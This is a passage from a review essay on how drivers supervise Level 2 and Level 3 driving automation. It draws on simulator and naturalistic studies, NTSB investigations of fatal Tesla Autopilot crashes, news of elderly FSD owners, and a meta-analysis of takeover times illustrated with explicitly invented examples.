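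Age is another possible explanation. Everyone in Ljubljana was under 40, while half the Seattle group were between 46 and 57. Strle and colleagues found no effect of age, but all their older participants were in Seattle, so this result depends on the 14 people there who responded.

### How few comparisons of behaviour there are

In 2021, Strle and colleagues knew of only two other relevant cross-cultural studies, one of which was Hergeth's. The other, *A cross-cultural analysis of driving behavior under critical situations* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), tested 20 Chinese and 21 German male students in a simulator. They encountered a motorcyclist who broke lane rules, a pedestrian crossing a street and a wild boar on a motorway. When the time to collision was the same, the Germans reacted faster to the boar. The Chinese students drove faster in the motorcycle scenario, although they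 rated that conflict as more severe than the Germans did.

Strle and colleagues describe the reaction times in Wang, Cheng and colleagues' study as takeover times, but that paper's abstract mentions no automation, so the students were probably driving manually. That leaves two experiments on takeovers, both in simulators, with 118 people in total. A Japanese-German programme described in SIP-adus' *International Collaboration on Human factors in Automated Driving* (2019) planned joint and separate experiments from 2019 to 2021, partly to define what drivers and systems need in different cultures. Joint experiments could avoid mismatched simulators if both countries used the same equipment.

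### Chinese users of current systems

China is the world's largest car market, so its drivers are important to any general account of how people use driver assistance. But the cross-country evidence on them is old. Hergeth's experiment dates from 2015 and L3Pilot's survey ended in early 2021, before the Level 3 cars now on Chinese roads were available. Feng's respondents had to imagine such cars from a short video.

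A more recent survey collected 287 valid responses from users of advanced assistance in China, including systems that do more than keep speed, distance and lane. The researchers sorted the drivers into four groups by what they knew about the systems. Understanding therefore varies even among current Chinese users, so a national average would not describe them all.

Chinese drivers also took part in several of the experiments described earlier, including those on watching video, openness and training novices, but none of these experiments compared them with drivers elsewhere. A better comparison would record Chinese and German owners of the same model on similar motorways, with the same cameras, after a similar period of ownership. Differences in how long they looked away would then be much harder to attribute to the car, the road or the questionnaire.

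## Recordings of drivers in real cars

Cameras and sensors in cars record what drivers do on ordinary trips on public roads, so researchers don't have to rely on drivers' own accounts. In a *naturalistic driving study*, people use the car as they normally would for weeks or months, and analysts then code the video. Researchers have used most of these studies to find out whether drivers in general are less attentive with the assistance on, and the studies provide much less evidence about which drivers are least attentive.

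### The average change

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared Level 2 assistance with manual driving. Nineteen were on real roads and 22 in simulators. The table shows the change with the assistance on, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Change | 95% confidence interval |
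|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Non-driving tasks, all studies | +0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Non-driving tasks, real roads | +0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Non-driving tasks, simulators | +0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |

The result for glances is the most reliable, since Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in it. The overall increase in non-driving tasks comes mainly from three simulator samples, and they did find signs of publication bias in that result.

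An average drop of half a standard deviation in watching the road still allows many exceptions. If that standard deviation is roughly the spread in how much drivers changed, and the changes follow a bell curve, about three in ten drivers watched the road at least as much with the assistance on as without it. Some of them would be in that group by chance.

Vasta and Biondi also tested whether the increase in looking away depended on the samples' make-up. It did not vary with average age, but it was smaller in samples with more women, by 0.014 for each percentage point. A sample that was half women would therefore show an increase about 0.4 smaller than one that was a fifth women. Both tests compare samples, which also differed in their cars, roads and tasks. The samples' average ages ran only from about 19 to 53, so the age test can't show much about drivers in their seventies. Vasta and Biondi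 also left out studies that tested only differences between people.

### Ten Volvo drivers

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known trial of how drivers change as they get used to Level 2. Researchers from IIHS and MIT lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel.

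IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that volunteers were at first about as engaged in driving with Pilot Assist as without it. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as they had been at the start. Adaptive cruise control alone had a weaker effect.

This evidence comes from little driving. A follow-up, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), reanalysed a later version of the same ten drivers' data. On motorway-type roads, the drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined 1.6 hours in the first two weeks and 1.0 hour (about six minutes per driver) in the last two.

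With Pilot Assist on, the time drivers spent manipulating a phone rose from 1.3% in the first fortnight to 6.3% in the second. Dividing that time by the average length of an episode gives about two episodes in the first fortnight and seven in the second. Hands-off driving rose from 0.5% to 6.2%, or from about five episodes to 20. One or two drivers could have produced most of either increase. The confidence interval for the change in phone use runs from a 96% fall in the odds to a thousandfold rise.

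### Two more groups in the same cars

The follow-up added two more groups, giving 29 drivers and 139.9 hours in all. The average ages of the three groups were between 42 and 47, and everyone lived around Boston. The non-driving tasks in the table include handling a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming and reaching for things.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
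| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| Time on tasks by hand, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Time on tasks by hand, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Time on tasks with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Time on tasks with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B did fewer things besides driving with Pilot Assist than without it, but they ended up doing more. Drivers in group C did twice as much with it as without it from the start, and this hardly changed.

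The groups differed in several ways that make it hard to tell whether group C contained a different kind of driver. Volvo changed the software twice between the groups, and group C's recruits had to meet a minimum weekly motorway mileage. In training, researchers told groups A and B mainly about the system's limits, but told group C about its benefits. Group C's training resembles the favourable introduction that made people watch the road less in the simulator experiment.

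Group C's figure may also make the group's behavior look worse than it was. Across all driving modes, its members spent 9.0% of their driving time holding a phone but only 0.5% manipulating one. A single driver who often kept a phone in one hand could account for much of the holding time, and Reagan and colleagues don't give figures for each driver that would rule this out.

Another possible explanation for the rise in groups A and B is that cautious drivers stopped using Pilot Assist, which all three groups used less in the second fortnight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious driver does other things 2% of the time with the assistance on and a relaxed driver 30%. If both use it for an hour, the average is 16%. If the cautious driver then stops using it, the average rises to 30%, although neither driver's behaviour with the assistance on has changed. Reagan and colleagues suggest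 that cautious users who abandoned the system made the rise look steeper.

At the start and end of the trial, the volunteers filled in surveys about their attitudes to technology. The follow-up does not relate their answers to what they did in the car or break the results down by age.

### Getting used to the system

Virginia Tech's recordings cover more drivers. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, analysed two naturalistic studies, one with 30 drivers and the other with 120. In the smaller group, using adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance together raised the odds of a visual or manual task by 80%, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the report. (An 80% increase in the odds would, for example, raise the share of time a driver spent on such tasks from 20% to 31%.) These drivers also looked away more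 often and for longer.

The larger group showed no such increase. Its drivers were less familiar with driving automation, and the AAA Foundation suggests that they may not have trusted it. But familiarity was not the only difference between the groups, since 22 of the 30 drivers in the smaller group were men, compared with half of the larger group.

Two shorter on-road experiments that Vasta and Biondi review had similar results. In both, only drivers with previous Level 2 experience did more non-driving tasks with the assistance on than without it. One compared the 12 inexperienced and 9 experienced drivers mentioned earlier, and the other had 32 participants.

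In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues found that drivers did more non-driving tasks when Level 2 was active than when it was available but switched off. Drivers without Level 2 experience took longer over tasks on the centre console or instrument panel, possibly because they were searching unfamiliar menus. A newcomer could therefore start fewer tasks but spend longer on each.

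A University of Utah study for the AAA Foundation casts some doubt on the idea that growing reliance on the system explains the changes. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people aged 18 to 55, none of whom had used advanced assistance before, a Level 2 car for six to eight weeks of commuting. The drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, though less when driving was demanding, and set off more system warnings as the weeks passed.

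The drivers also did more non-driving tasks over time, but the increase showed no sign of depending on whether the automation was on. Strayer and colleagues therefore doubt that overreliance caused it. Perhaps people were getting used to the car or forgetting about the cameras. In the Volvo trial, the clearest increases came with Pilot Assist, but with so few hours of use, the two results may not conflict.

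Strayer and colleagues also took people on test drives over the same stretches of motorway before and after those weeks of familiarisation. Everyone had to use the system both times, which avoids the problem of cautious drivers dropping out. At first, people seemed to pay more attention with the automation on than when driving by hand. Afterwards, their attention with it on had fallen, but only on the simpler stretch of road, and recordings of brain activity showed no loss. This is some evidence that individual drivers come to relax, at least where the road is easy.

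Drivers' trust did not influence how they rated the automation or the experience of driving with it. This fits the theory that a general disposition to trust matters less once people know a system, but the ratings do not measure how closely drivers watched it.

### Drivers in their seventies

These recordings include few older drivers. The commuters in the AAA Foundation's study were all 55 or younger, and the drivers in Virginia Tech's larger group were all 54 or younger.

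In a separate study of older drivers, Virginia Tech gave 18 people aged 70 to 79 a car with adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping assistance and warnings for six weeks each, according to Safe-D's *Senior Mixer SMX Project Highlights*. *Examining Seniors’ Adaptation to Mixed Function Automated Vehicles* reports that the drivers generally managed their speed better in these cars, and that adaptive cruise control may have reduced hard acceleration and braking. But they kept their lane less well on trips when they used adaptive cruise control.

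The last result is not comparable to the unsteady steering of older drivers in simulators, although the two look similar. The simulator studies compared older drivers with younger ones just after a takeover. Here the comparison is between trips, and the older drivers may have been steering throughout, because adaptive cruise control handles only speed. People also tend to use cruise control on particular kinds of road, and the road itself could affect lane-keeping. These results concern vehicle control rather than attention, so they neither confirm nor contradict the simulator finding that older drivers look away less at Level 2.

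*Exploring Driver Distraction in Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation*, by Antin, Klauer and colleagues at Virginia Tech, compares middle-aged and older drivers, using one study of 82 people who drove Level 2 cars for four weeks and another of 14 older adults. With only 14 older adults, even a comparison with all 82 people in the other study would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.8 standard deviations. The two studies may also have differed in more than the age of their drivers.

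### Do a few drivers account for most long glances?

American guidelines for in-car devices treat a single glance of more than two seconds away from the road as a sign of distraction. The guidelines were written for manual driving, but the threshold is a convenient definition of a long glance.

Averages can hide changes in long glances. Vasta and Biondi summarise a study by Noble and colleagues that recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation active, the drivers looked away more often and their longest glance was longer, but their average glance was not. The increase in the longest glance doesn't prove that drivers were more willing to take long glances, because a driver's longest glance tends to be longer when they make more glances.

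In MIT's recordings of Tesla owners, glances away from the road were longer and more frequent with Autopilot on, and drivers took their hands off the wheel more. Reagan and colleagues note that the Tesla drivers drove hands-free far more than the Volvo drivers. The Tesla drivers owned their cars and the Volvo drivers had borrowed theirs, so the difference could come from the people, the system or how long they had used it.

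None of these results establishes whether a few drivers account for most long glances, or whether the same drivers look away most from week to week. The Volvo follow-up coded what drivers did with their hands, not each glance, and it does not rank the drivers.

In the last two weeks, one member of group C accounted for 87% of the group's hands-off driving with adaptive cruise control. This is weak evidence that such driving is concentrated in a few drivers, because the whole group spent only 0.3% of 8.2 hours driving this way, or about a minute and a half. That driver was also steering with a leg, which the analysts had counted as steering when they could see it.

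Use of Pilot Assist was concentrated in Group C, whose nine drivers accounted for 82% of all hours with the system. Individual drivers in the trial made between 8 and 45 trips. A driver who uses the assistance ten times as much as another will probably make more long glances in total, even if the two are equally attentive. Researchers therefore need to report each driver's rate of long glances as well as each driver's share of the total.

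A few drivers can account for a large share of episodes by chance alone. Group A had roughly 20 episodes of hands-off driving with Pilot Assist in its second fortnight. If all ten drivers had been equally likely to be responsible for each episode, the top three would still have accounted for about half of them on average. To show that some drivers are persistently worse, researchers would have to check whether the same drivers also have the most episodes in a separate set of trips. Comparing odd days with even days would be better than comparing the first fortnight with the second, because drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to the car.

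Such a check needs many hours of recordings from each of many drivers, which is expensive. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) uses about 97 hours of MIT recordings from two Tesla drivers, collected over three years. That is enough to study how one person's behaviour varies with the road, but not how drivers in general differ. The Volvo trial has the opposite problem, with 29 drivers but an average of under five hours each.

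### Why real emergencies are missing

The recordings contain even less about emergency takeovers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a driver using Level 2 has to prevent a crash once every 50,000 miles. The three Volvo groups covered about 2,000 miles with Pilot Assist, so the chance of recording at least one such emergency would be about 4%.

Comparing drivers would take far more assisted driving. Recording five emergencies per driver would require 250,000 assisted miles each, which would take more than a century at the rate group C used Pilot Assist. Even then, the emergencies would differ in difficulty, and the most watchful drivers might have very few because they stepped in before anything became critical.

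Ordinary takeovers are easier to record. Drivers often switch the assistance off themselves, and Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020) studied these moments in *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*. Sometimes the assistance switches itself off. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer examined how 14 drivers' visual attention and vehicle control changed when this happened in *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*.

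Researchers can instead stage takeover requests on public roads, so that every driver faces a similar one. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* describes a study in which a hidden driver controlled a supposedly automated car. Participants knew that a second driver was there as a safety precaution, which may have encouraged some of their long glances away from the road. They were also all Volvo employees.

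## Crash investigations and reports on individual drivers

Crash investigators study emergencies that drivers failed to handle, which recordings of ordinary driving rarely capture. They work out what the driver did beforehand, sometimes to the second. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has done this for several fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph, and its driver, 40-year-old Joshua Brown, died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip from the car's data.

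Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, and once went nearly six minutes without detecting them. It displayed seven messages to hold the wheel and added a chime to six of them, but never reached the louder second chime. The equal number of messages and touches suggests that Brown touched the wheel when prompted and then let go.

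Brown's last action was to raise the set speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds, but Brown did not brake or steer. The car didn't brake either, because Tesla had not designed it to identify crossing traffic.

Nobody knows what he was doing instead. Some media outlets reported that he was watching a film, which his family's lawyer called "unequivocally false", according to Fortune (2017). Investigators found no evidence that he was using any of his devices, though damage to his phone and one laptop left those results inconclusive. They also found no sign of fatigue, alcohol or drugs.

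The 25 seconds are weaker evidence of inattention than they look. The NTSB calls steering-wheel sensing a poor measure of engagement, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. A driver with both hands in his lap may also be watching closely. Brown's failure to respond to a lorry that he had up to ten seconds to see is much better evidence of inattention.

### Mountain View, 2018

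Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, died after his Tesla Model X crashed in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp, where it hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), he did not respond because he relied too much on Autopilot and was distracted, probably by a game on his phone.

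Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020) says Huang had reported that Autopilot steered towards that area on earlier trips, and that the car's data showed he had corrected it. The car did not detect his hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash, and there was no sign of braking or evasive action.

### The driver's part and the design's part

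The NTSB names a "probable cause" and contributing factors but, by regulation, does not assign blame. The table lists these findings for the Williston and Mountain View crashes and for a third fatal crash, at Delray Beach, Florida.

| | Williston, 2016 | Mountain View, 2018 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Man, 40 | Man, 38 | Man, 50 |
| Driver's part | Inattention due to overreliance | Distraction, probably by a phone game, and overreliance | Inattention due to overreliance |
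| Design's part | Let the driver disengage for long periods and ignore Tesla's guidance | Steered out of the lane; monitored the driver ineffectively | Let the driver disengage; worked outside the conditions Tesla designed it for |
| Other causes | Lorry driver failed to give way | Damaged crash cushion made the injuries worse | Lorry driver failed to give way |

The design played a more direct part in the Mountain View crash, where the car's own steering is part of the probable cause. At Williston, the NTSB lists the design as contributing to the driver's overreliance. Because the design contributed to the crash through that overreliance, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the crash belonged to each. Courts, however, do have to divide responsibility. In 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million after finding Autopilot partly responsible for another fatal crash, according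 to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*.

"Overreliance" in these reports describes behaviour rather than a measured trait, and it explains less than it seems to. In its probable cause for the Williston crash, the NTSB attributed Brown's inattention to overreliance, but elsewhere in the same report it found that the reason for his inattention could not be determined. Perhaps the NTSB meant that overreliance made him feel free to look away, and that only what he was looking at is unknown. Even so, it inferred the overreliance from how he used the car, so the word adds little to the record of what he did.

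After the Williston crash, Tesla shortened the time that drivers could go without touching the wheel and added a lockout after three warnings in one trip. Brown had received more than three, so the new rule would have switched off his steering assistance had he behaved the same way. Huang crashed 18 months after that update. The car had not detected his hands on the wheel for six seconds, but the updated system waited two or three minutes at motorway speed before its first warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says* reports that the NTSB told Tesla after Huang's crash that it expected misuse to continue without better driver monitoring.

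### Is knowing the technology any protection?

Brown and Huang are tempting examples of experts whom expertise failed to protect. The evidence supports this much better for Huang than for Brown.

Brown was a former Navy SEAL who travelled a lot for work. He bought the car new in 2015, so he had owned it for between 4 and 16 months, and he used Autopilot almost continuously on his last trip. Despite this experience, the NTSB concluded that his pattern of use showed "a lack of understanding of system limitations", because he had driven hands-free for long periods on roads for which Tesla had not intended Autopilot.

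That conclusion also goes further than the evidence. The same report acknowledges that Brown either did not know the manual's guidance or did not heed it, and only not knowing it would be a lack of understanding. The guidance was also unclear. The manual restricted automatic steering to "highways and limited-access roads", and Christopher Hart, a Board member, pointed out in a separate statement that the road at Williston was arguably a highway. Hart added that few owners read the manual, and that many who are impressed by their car may experiment to test its limits. Some of the Tesla enthusiasts Nordhoff interviewed described doing this.

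Huang's case is clearer because he knew that Autopilot made a particular mistake at a particular place, and he had acted on that knowledge before. Such specific knowledge is far more useful than knowing in general that software can fail. His crash shows that a driver who has seen a fault will not always be ready for it.

His knowledge may still have been useful, since each earlier correction may have prevented the same crash. If a commuter's car makes the same dangerous mistake on each of 200 trips, and the commuter catches it 99% of the time, the chance of missing it at least once is 87%, assuming the trips are independent. So even a very good supervisor can be likely to crash eventually if the fault keeps happening. The remedy is to repair the fault or withdraw the assistance at that spot.

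Drivers may also become less careful when the system works well. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Krikorian (2026) uses his own accident to illustrate how near-perfect performance leads to complacency. He was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. A driver in that position correctly learns that the system nearly always works, and becomes less ready for the rare times it fails.

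### Reading a personality into a crash

Brown had nine traffic violations in just over five years, eight of them for speeding. The last was for driving 64 mph in a 35 mph zone. On the day of the crash he had set his speed 9 mph above the limit, faster than at least 85% of the traffic that investigators later measured on that road. Sensation seekers tend to report more speeding, so Brown may have been one.

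But nobody gave him a questionnaire, and someone who drives a lot for work has more chances to get a ticket. His official records also showed no reportable crashes or licence suspensions. If his record had been spotless, people could have blamed the same crash on a careful man being lulled into complacency. Investigators look through a driver's past only after a crash, when almost anything in it can seem like a warning sign.

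### Owners in their eighties and nineties

In November 2026, several news stories described much older Tesla owners. Unlike Brown and Huang, some of them use the assistance *because* their own driving has got worse.

Joan Spalding, 89, lives on a steep, winding road outside Denver. After several minor collisions, she had a serious crash two years ago while turning left, which convinced her that her abilities were no longer what she wanted them to be. Her son suggested a Tesla, and she now barely touches the wheel or pedals, she told NPR in Texas Public Radio's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety*. She says that without Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, she would have to leave the house she and her late husband built.

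Larry Dimmock, 98, appears in a video that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has shared several times. Dimmock told NPR that he is still a pretty good driver but not as good as his car, and that it lets him make trips he otherwise probably wouldn't. In the video, he says he trusts the system enough that he doesn't feel he has to watch every junction, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Elon Musk promovează cazul unui șofer de 98 de ani*. A third owner, a 90-year-old former doctor, no longer trusts his reflexes and lets his Tesla drive him around, according to Bored Panda's *90-Year-Old Who No Longer Trusts His Reflexes Lets His Tesla Drive Him* (2026).

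Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026) promotes the system with the story of a 93-year-old who can now visit her son 400 miles away. According to a footnote, the driver must stay attentive and ready to take over at any time.

Dimmock said in the video that the car had made no error in two or three months. If he had driven, say, 1,500 miles in that time, the car could still have an error rate as high as about one every 500 miles, at 95% confidence. A driver who doesn't watch every junction also won't notice every error there.

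These owners are also older than anyone in the Newcastle experiments or Virginia Tech's six-week study. Simulator results suggested that older people might follow a Level 2 system's rules more conscientiously than younger people. Dimmock, who was 98, seems to be an exception, but one driver can't show whether the tendency exists.

### Mobility and the warnings

Alexandra Mueller, the IIHS researcher behind the owner surveys described earlier, worries that older drivers will not be ready or able to take control in an emergency. She says it is very unsafe for people to supervise the car when they are no longer fully competent because of age-related decline. Bryan Reimer, who studies drivers and technology at MIT, told NPR that he finds the system impressive and steadily improving, but would not use it himself or suggest it to people he loves. Tesla claims that FSD is up to nine times safer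 than human driving, but Reimer says the company releases too little data for anyone else to check.

Both sides can be right about the same driver, because whether the system makes her safer depends on how often it fails and how often she would make mistakes without it. In a hypothetical case, a driver makes a dangerous mistake every 4,000 miles on her own, and the system makes one every 10,000 miles. She is safer per mile with the system on, even if she never catches its mistakes, but the overall benefit disappears if she drives two and a half times as far as before. If the system instead makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, she has to catch three-quarters of them to match her own driving.

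The effect on safety also depends on what the person would do without the car. Spalding was still driving when she got the Tesla, so the fair comparison is with her own driving. But Tesla is also appealing to people who have already stopped driving, according to PYMNTS's *Tesla Wants to Hand Seniors Their Car Keys Back*. They would otherwise be driven by someone else or stay at home, so their return to driving adds a risk to other road users.

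The system may also make mistakes where older drivers are least able to correct them, such as at traffic signals. Osmonbekov cites a 2025 University of Iowa study in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals. The study's lead author suggested declining vision or slower reactions as possible reasons. The same year, federal regulators opened an investigation into Teslas that ran red lights with FSD on, initially citing six crashes.

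*Forget rideshare. How seniors are using Teslas for transportation* (2026) quotes a 78-year-old retired General Motors engineer who uses FSD 98% of the time and considers it as good a driver as he is. He may well be right, but his technical background doesn't guarantee it, because a driver and a system can be equally good on ordinary trips and still differ in the rare situations that cause crashes.

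### Selection on the outcome

The NTSB investigated Brown and Huang because they died, and the owners in their eighties and nineties made the news because the technology was working for them. Both groups drew attention because of how things turned out, which statisticians call *selection on the outcome*. The crash reports leave out inattentive users who were lucky enough not to crash, and the favorable news stories leave out older users who crashed or gave up on the system.

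Suppose that in eight of ten fatal crashes, the driver had used the system for more than a year. Whether this is evidence that experience is dangerous depends on how much of all assisted driving such experienced users do.

| Experienced users' share of assisted miles | Their crash rate compared with newcomers' |
|---|---|
| 50% | Four times as high |
| 80% | The same |
| 95% | About a fifth as high |

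Calculating a crash rate requires dividing the eight crashes by the miles driven. Without the mileage, the ten crashes are compatible with experience increasing crash risk, having no effect on it, or greatly reducing it.

The same goes for sex. All three drivers in the NTSB cases above were men, but so were 71% of the Autopilot users in the 2021 IIHS survey. If men and women had the same risk and the 71% share also applied in earlier years, all three drivers in a set of three crashes would be men about 36% of the time.

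A crash rate for older owners can't be calculated, because Tesla has not said how many FSD subscribers are old or whether it tracks this. PYMNTS puts active subscriptions at 1.74 million and licensed American drivers aged 70 and over at about 36 million. Even if every subscription belonged to a different driver in that age group, fewer than 5% of the group would have one. The true share must be lower, but these figures are not enough to estimate it.

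Individual cases can still show that something can happen, and how. Huang's crash showed that a driver can know about a fault, correct it repeatedly and still die from it. The Delray Beach crash repeated the Williston crash almost exactly, with a different driver, nearly three years later, which makes it harder to attribute the first crash to one man's peculiarities.

### What crash records would need to contain

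American crash data can include the driver's age. The Iowa study used such data to compare age groups, but it examined older people's driving errors, not how well they supervise assistance. To compare age groups in assisted driving, researchers would also need to know whether the system was on in each crash and how many miles each group drives with it on.

In its Williston report, the NTSB recommended that federal regulators require manufacturers to report crashes and miles driven with such systems active. Those figures would give an overall crash rate, but not rates by age or experience, which the recommendation doesn't mention. The report also cites a Governors Highway Safety Association proposal to add a vehicle's automation level to registration, licensing and crash records, but this would have started at Level 3 and left out cars like Brown's.

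Experience is harder to establish than age. The Williston report's section on Brown's background gives the year he bought the car, but not how long he had been driving or how many miles he had driven with Autopilot. Investigators could probably have gotten the Autopilot mileage from the car's memory card, which normally keeps a record for the vehicle's whole life. But Tesla gave them data for only the 42 hours before the crash, and only Tesla had the software to read the data.

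Lifetime records of that kind would allow two better comparisons. Researchers could match each driver who crashed with several owners of the same model who had driven similar distances without crashing, and check whether the drivers who crashed had habitually gone longer without touching the wheel. They could also compare the crash trip with the same driver's earlier trips. This would show whether Brown had been taking the same risk for months, or whether 25 seconds of wheel contact in 37 minutes was unusual for him, which would make his last trip poor evidence of what kind of driver he was.

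## How much the driver explains and how much the situation does

Crash investigators can't find out whether another driver would have avoided the same crash. Experimenters can come closer, because they put many people through the same takeover and can put each person through several. Their pooled results show that circumstances such as the time available change takeover times considerably, while age has no consistent effect. How much drivers differ overall is harder to learn from these results, because most analyses pool group averages.

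### What changes the average takeover time

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. They analysed the results in three ways. In a within-study analysis, they compared conditions inside the same experiment, such as holding a device and not holding one, so little else differed. In a between-study analysis, they correlated features of the experiments, such as the participants' average age, with average takeover times. This used more data, but experiments differ in many ways at once. They also combined both kinds of comparison in a mixed-effects model, which estimated each factor's effect with the others held constant and gave every experiment its own baseline.

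| Change | Within studies | Mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available (model: low instead of high urgency) | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Audible alert instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | – |
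| Older instead of younger drivers | No clear effect | No reliable effect |

The model's figures apply to an urgent Level 3 takeover that would otherwise take about two seconds. The within-study figures for audible alerts and traffic each come from five or fewer studies, and the effect of traffic is disputed. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports shorter takeover times in heavier traffic.

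The result for age is weaker evidence than it looks. Only six studies compared age groups, and one of them compared 18-year-olds with 37-year-olds. With six studies, Zhang and colleagues' test can give a significant result only if all six results differ in the same direction.

Across studies, older groups took longer to take over (r = 0.22). Age explained 5% of the variance in average take-over time, while the time available before a collision explained 28%. But experimenters tended to give older groups less urgent scenarios, in which people of any age take longer. Age was no longer a predictor in the mixed-effects model, which adjusts for urgency.

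Zhang and colleagues suggest that caution may offset older drivers' slower responses.

About 78% of the variance in takeover time that the model's factors left unexplained was between experiments rather than between conditions in the same experiment. An experiment one standard deviation slower than the model predicted had takeover times about 45% longer, a larger effect than that of holding a device. Experiments differ in driving speed, the loudness of the alert and who takes part, so comparing one laboratory's older drivers with another's younger ones is very unreliable.

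### What averages leave out

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues can't show that the driver matters little, because each of its 520 takeover times is the mean or median of a group. If takeover times in a group of 20 have a standard deviation of one second, chance differences in who takes part move the group's average by only about 0.2 seconds. Doubling that standard deviation would raise this to about 0.4 seconds. The 520 averages had a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, so even a large change in how much individuals differ would be hard to see among them.

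The averages may leave out the slowest drivers. Someone who never responds has no takeover time, so researchers exclude them, as happened with six of the 20 participants in Seattle. The time budget also limits recorded takeover times, because the car hits something once that time runs out.

The standard deviation, reported for 397 of the 520 results, is more informative about individuals. It correlated strongly with the mean (r = 0.82), so conditions that slow the average driver also increase the differences between drivers. Suppose the standard deviation is always 40% of the mean, and a distraction raises the mean from two seconds to three. A driver two standard deviations slower than average then goes from 3.6 seconds to 5.4, an increase of 1.8 seconds compared with one second for the average driver.

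Conversely, a better alert that shortens the average probably helps slow drivers most. But the correlation can't show that the same people are slow every time. It also reveals little about the most extreme cases. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) describes collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times. A driver who has fallen asleep may be far slower than any standard deviation would suggest.

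### Splitting the variance

Researchers who record the same people in several situations can split the variance into lasting differences between drivers, differences between situations, the interaction between the two (some situations are harder for some drivers than for others) and noise. Separating the interaction from noise requires at least two tries by each driver in each situation. **The takeover times below, in seconds, are invented.**

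| Driver | Light traffic, two tries | Heavy traffic, two tries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 1.6, 2.4 | 2.6, 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Finn | 1.6, 2.4 | 4.6, 5.4 | 3.5 |
| *Average* | *2.0* | *4.0* | *3.0* |

The situation accounts for 60% of the variance here, the driver for 15%, the interaction between them for 15% and noise for 10%. With real data, researchers also correct for chance variation in each average. Finn is one second slower than Eva on average, but he is just as fast as she is in light traffic and two seconds slower in heavy traffic. The interaction describes Finn as much as his average does, and an earlier warning in heavy traffic would help him more than an earlier warning everywhere.

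The *intraclass correlation* is the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between drivers. It is also the expected correlation between two takeovers by the same driver. Its value depends on which differences the total variance includes. In the example, it is 0.15 if the total includes the differences between light and heavy traffic, and 0.38 if the researcher removes them first.

The share of variance explained by the driver also depends on which situations the researcher chose. In light traffic alone, Eva and Finn don't differ, so the driver explains 0% of the variance, compared with 86% in heavy traffic alone. No single figure can therefore describe how much the driver explains. A study of varied drivers in one difficult scenario will produce a higher share than a study of similar drivers in very different scenarios.

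### Age compared with everything else about a driver

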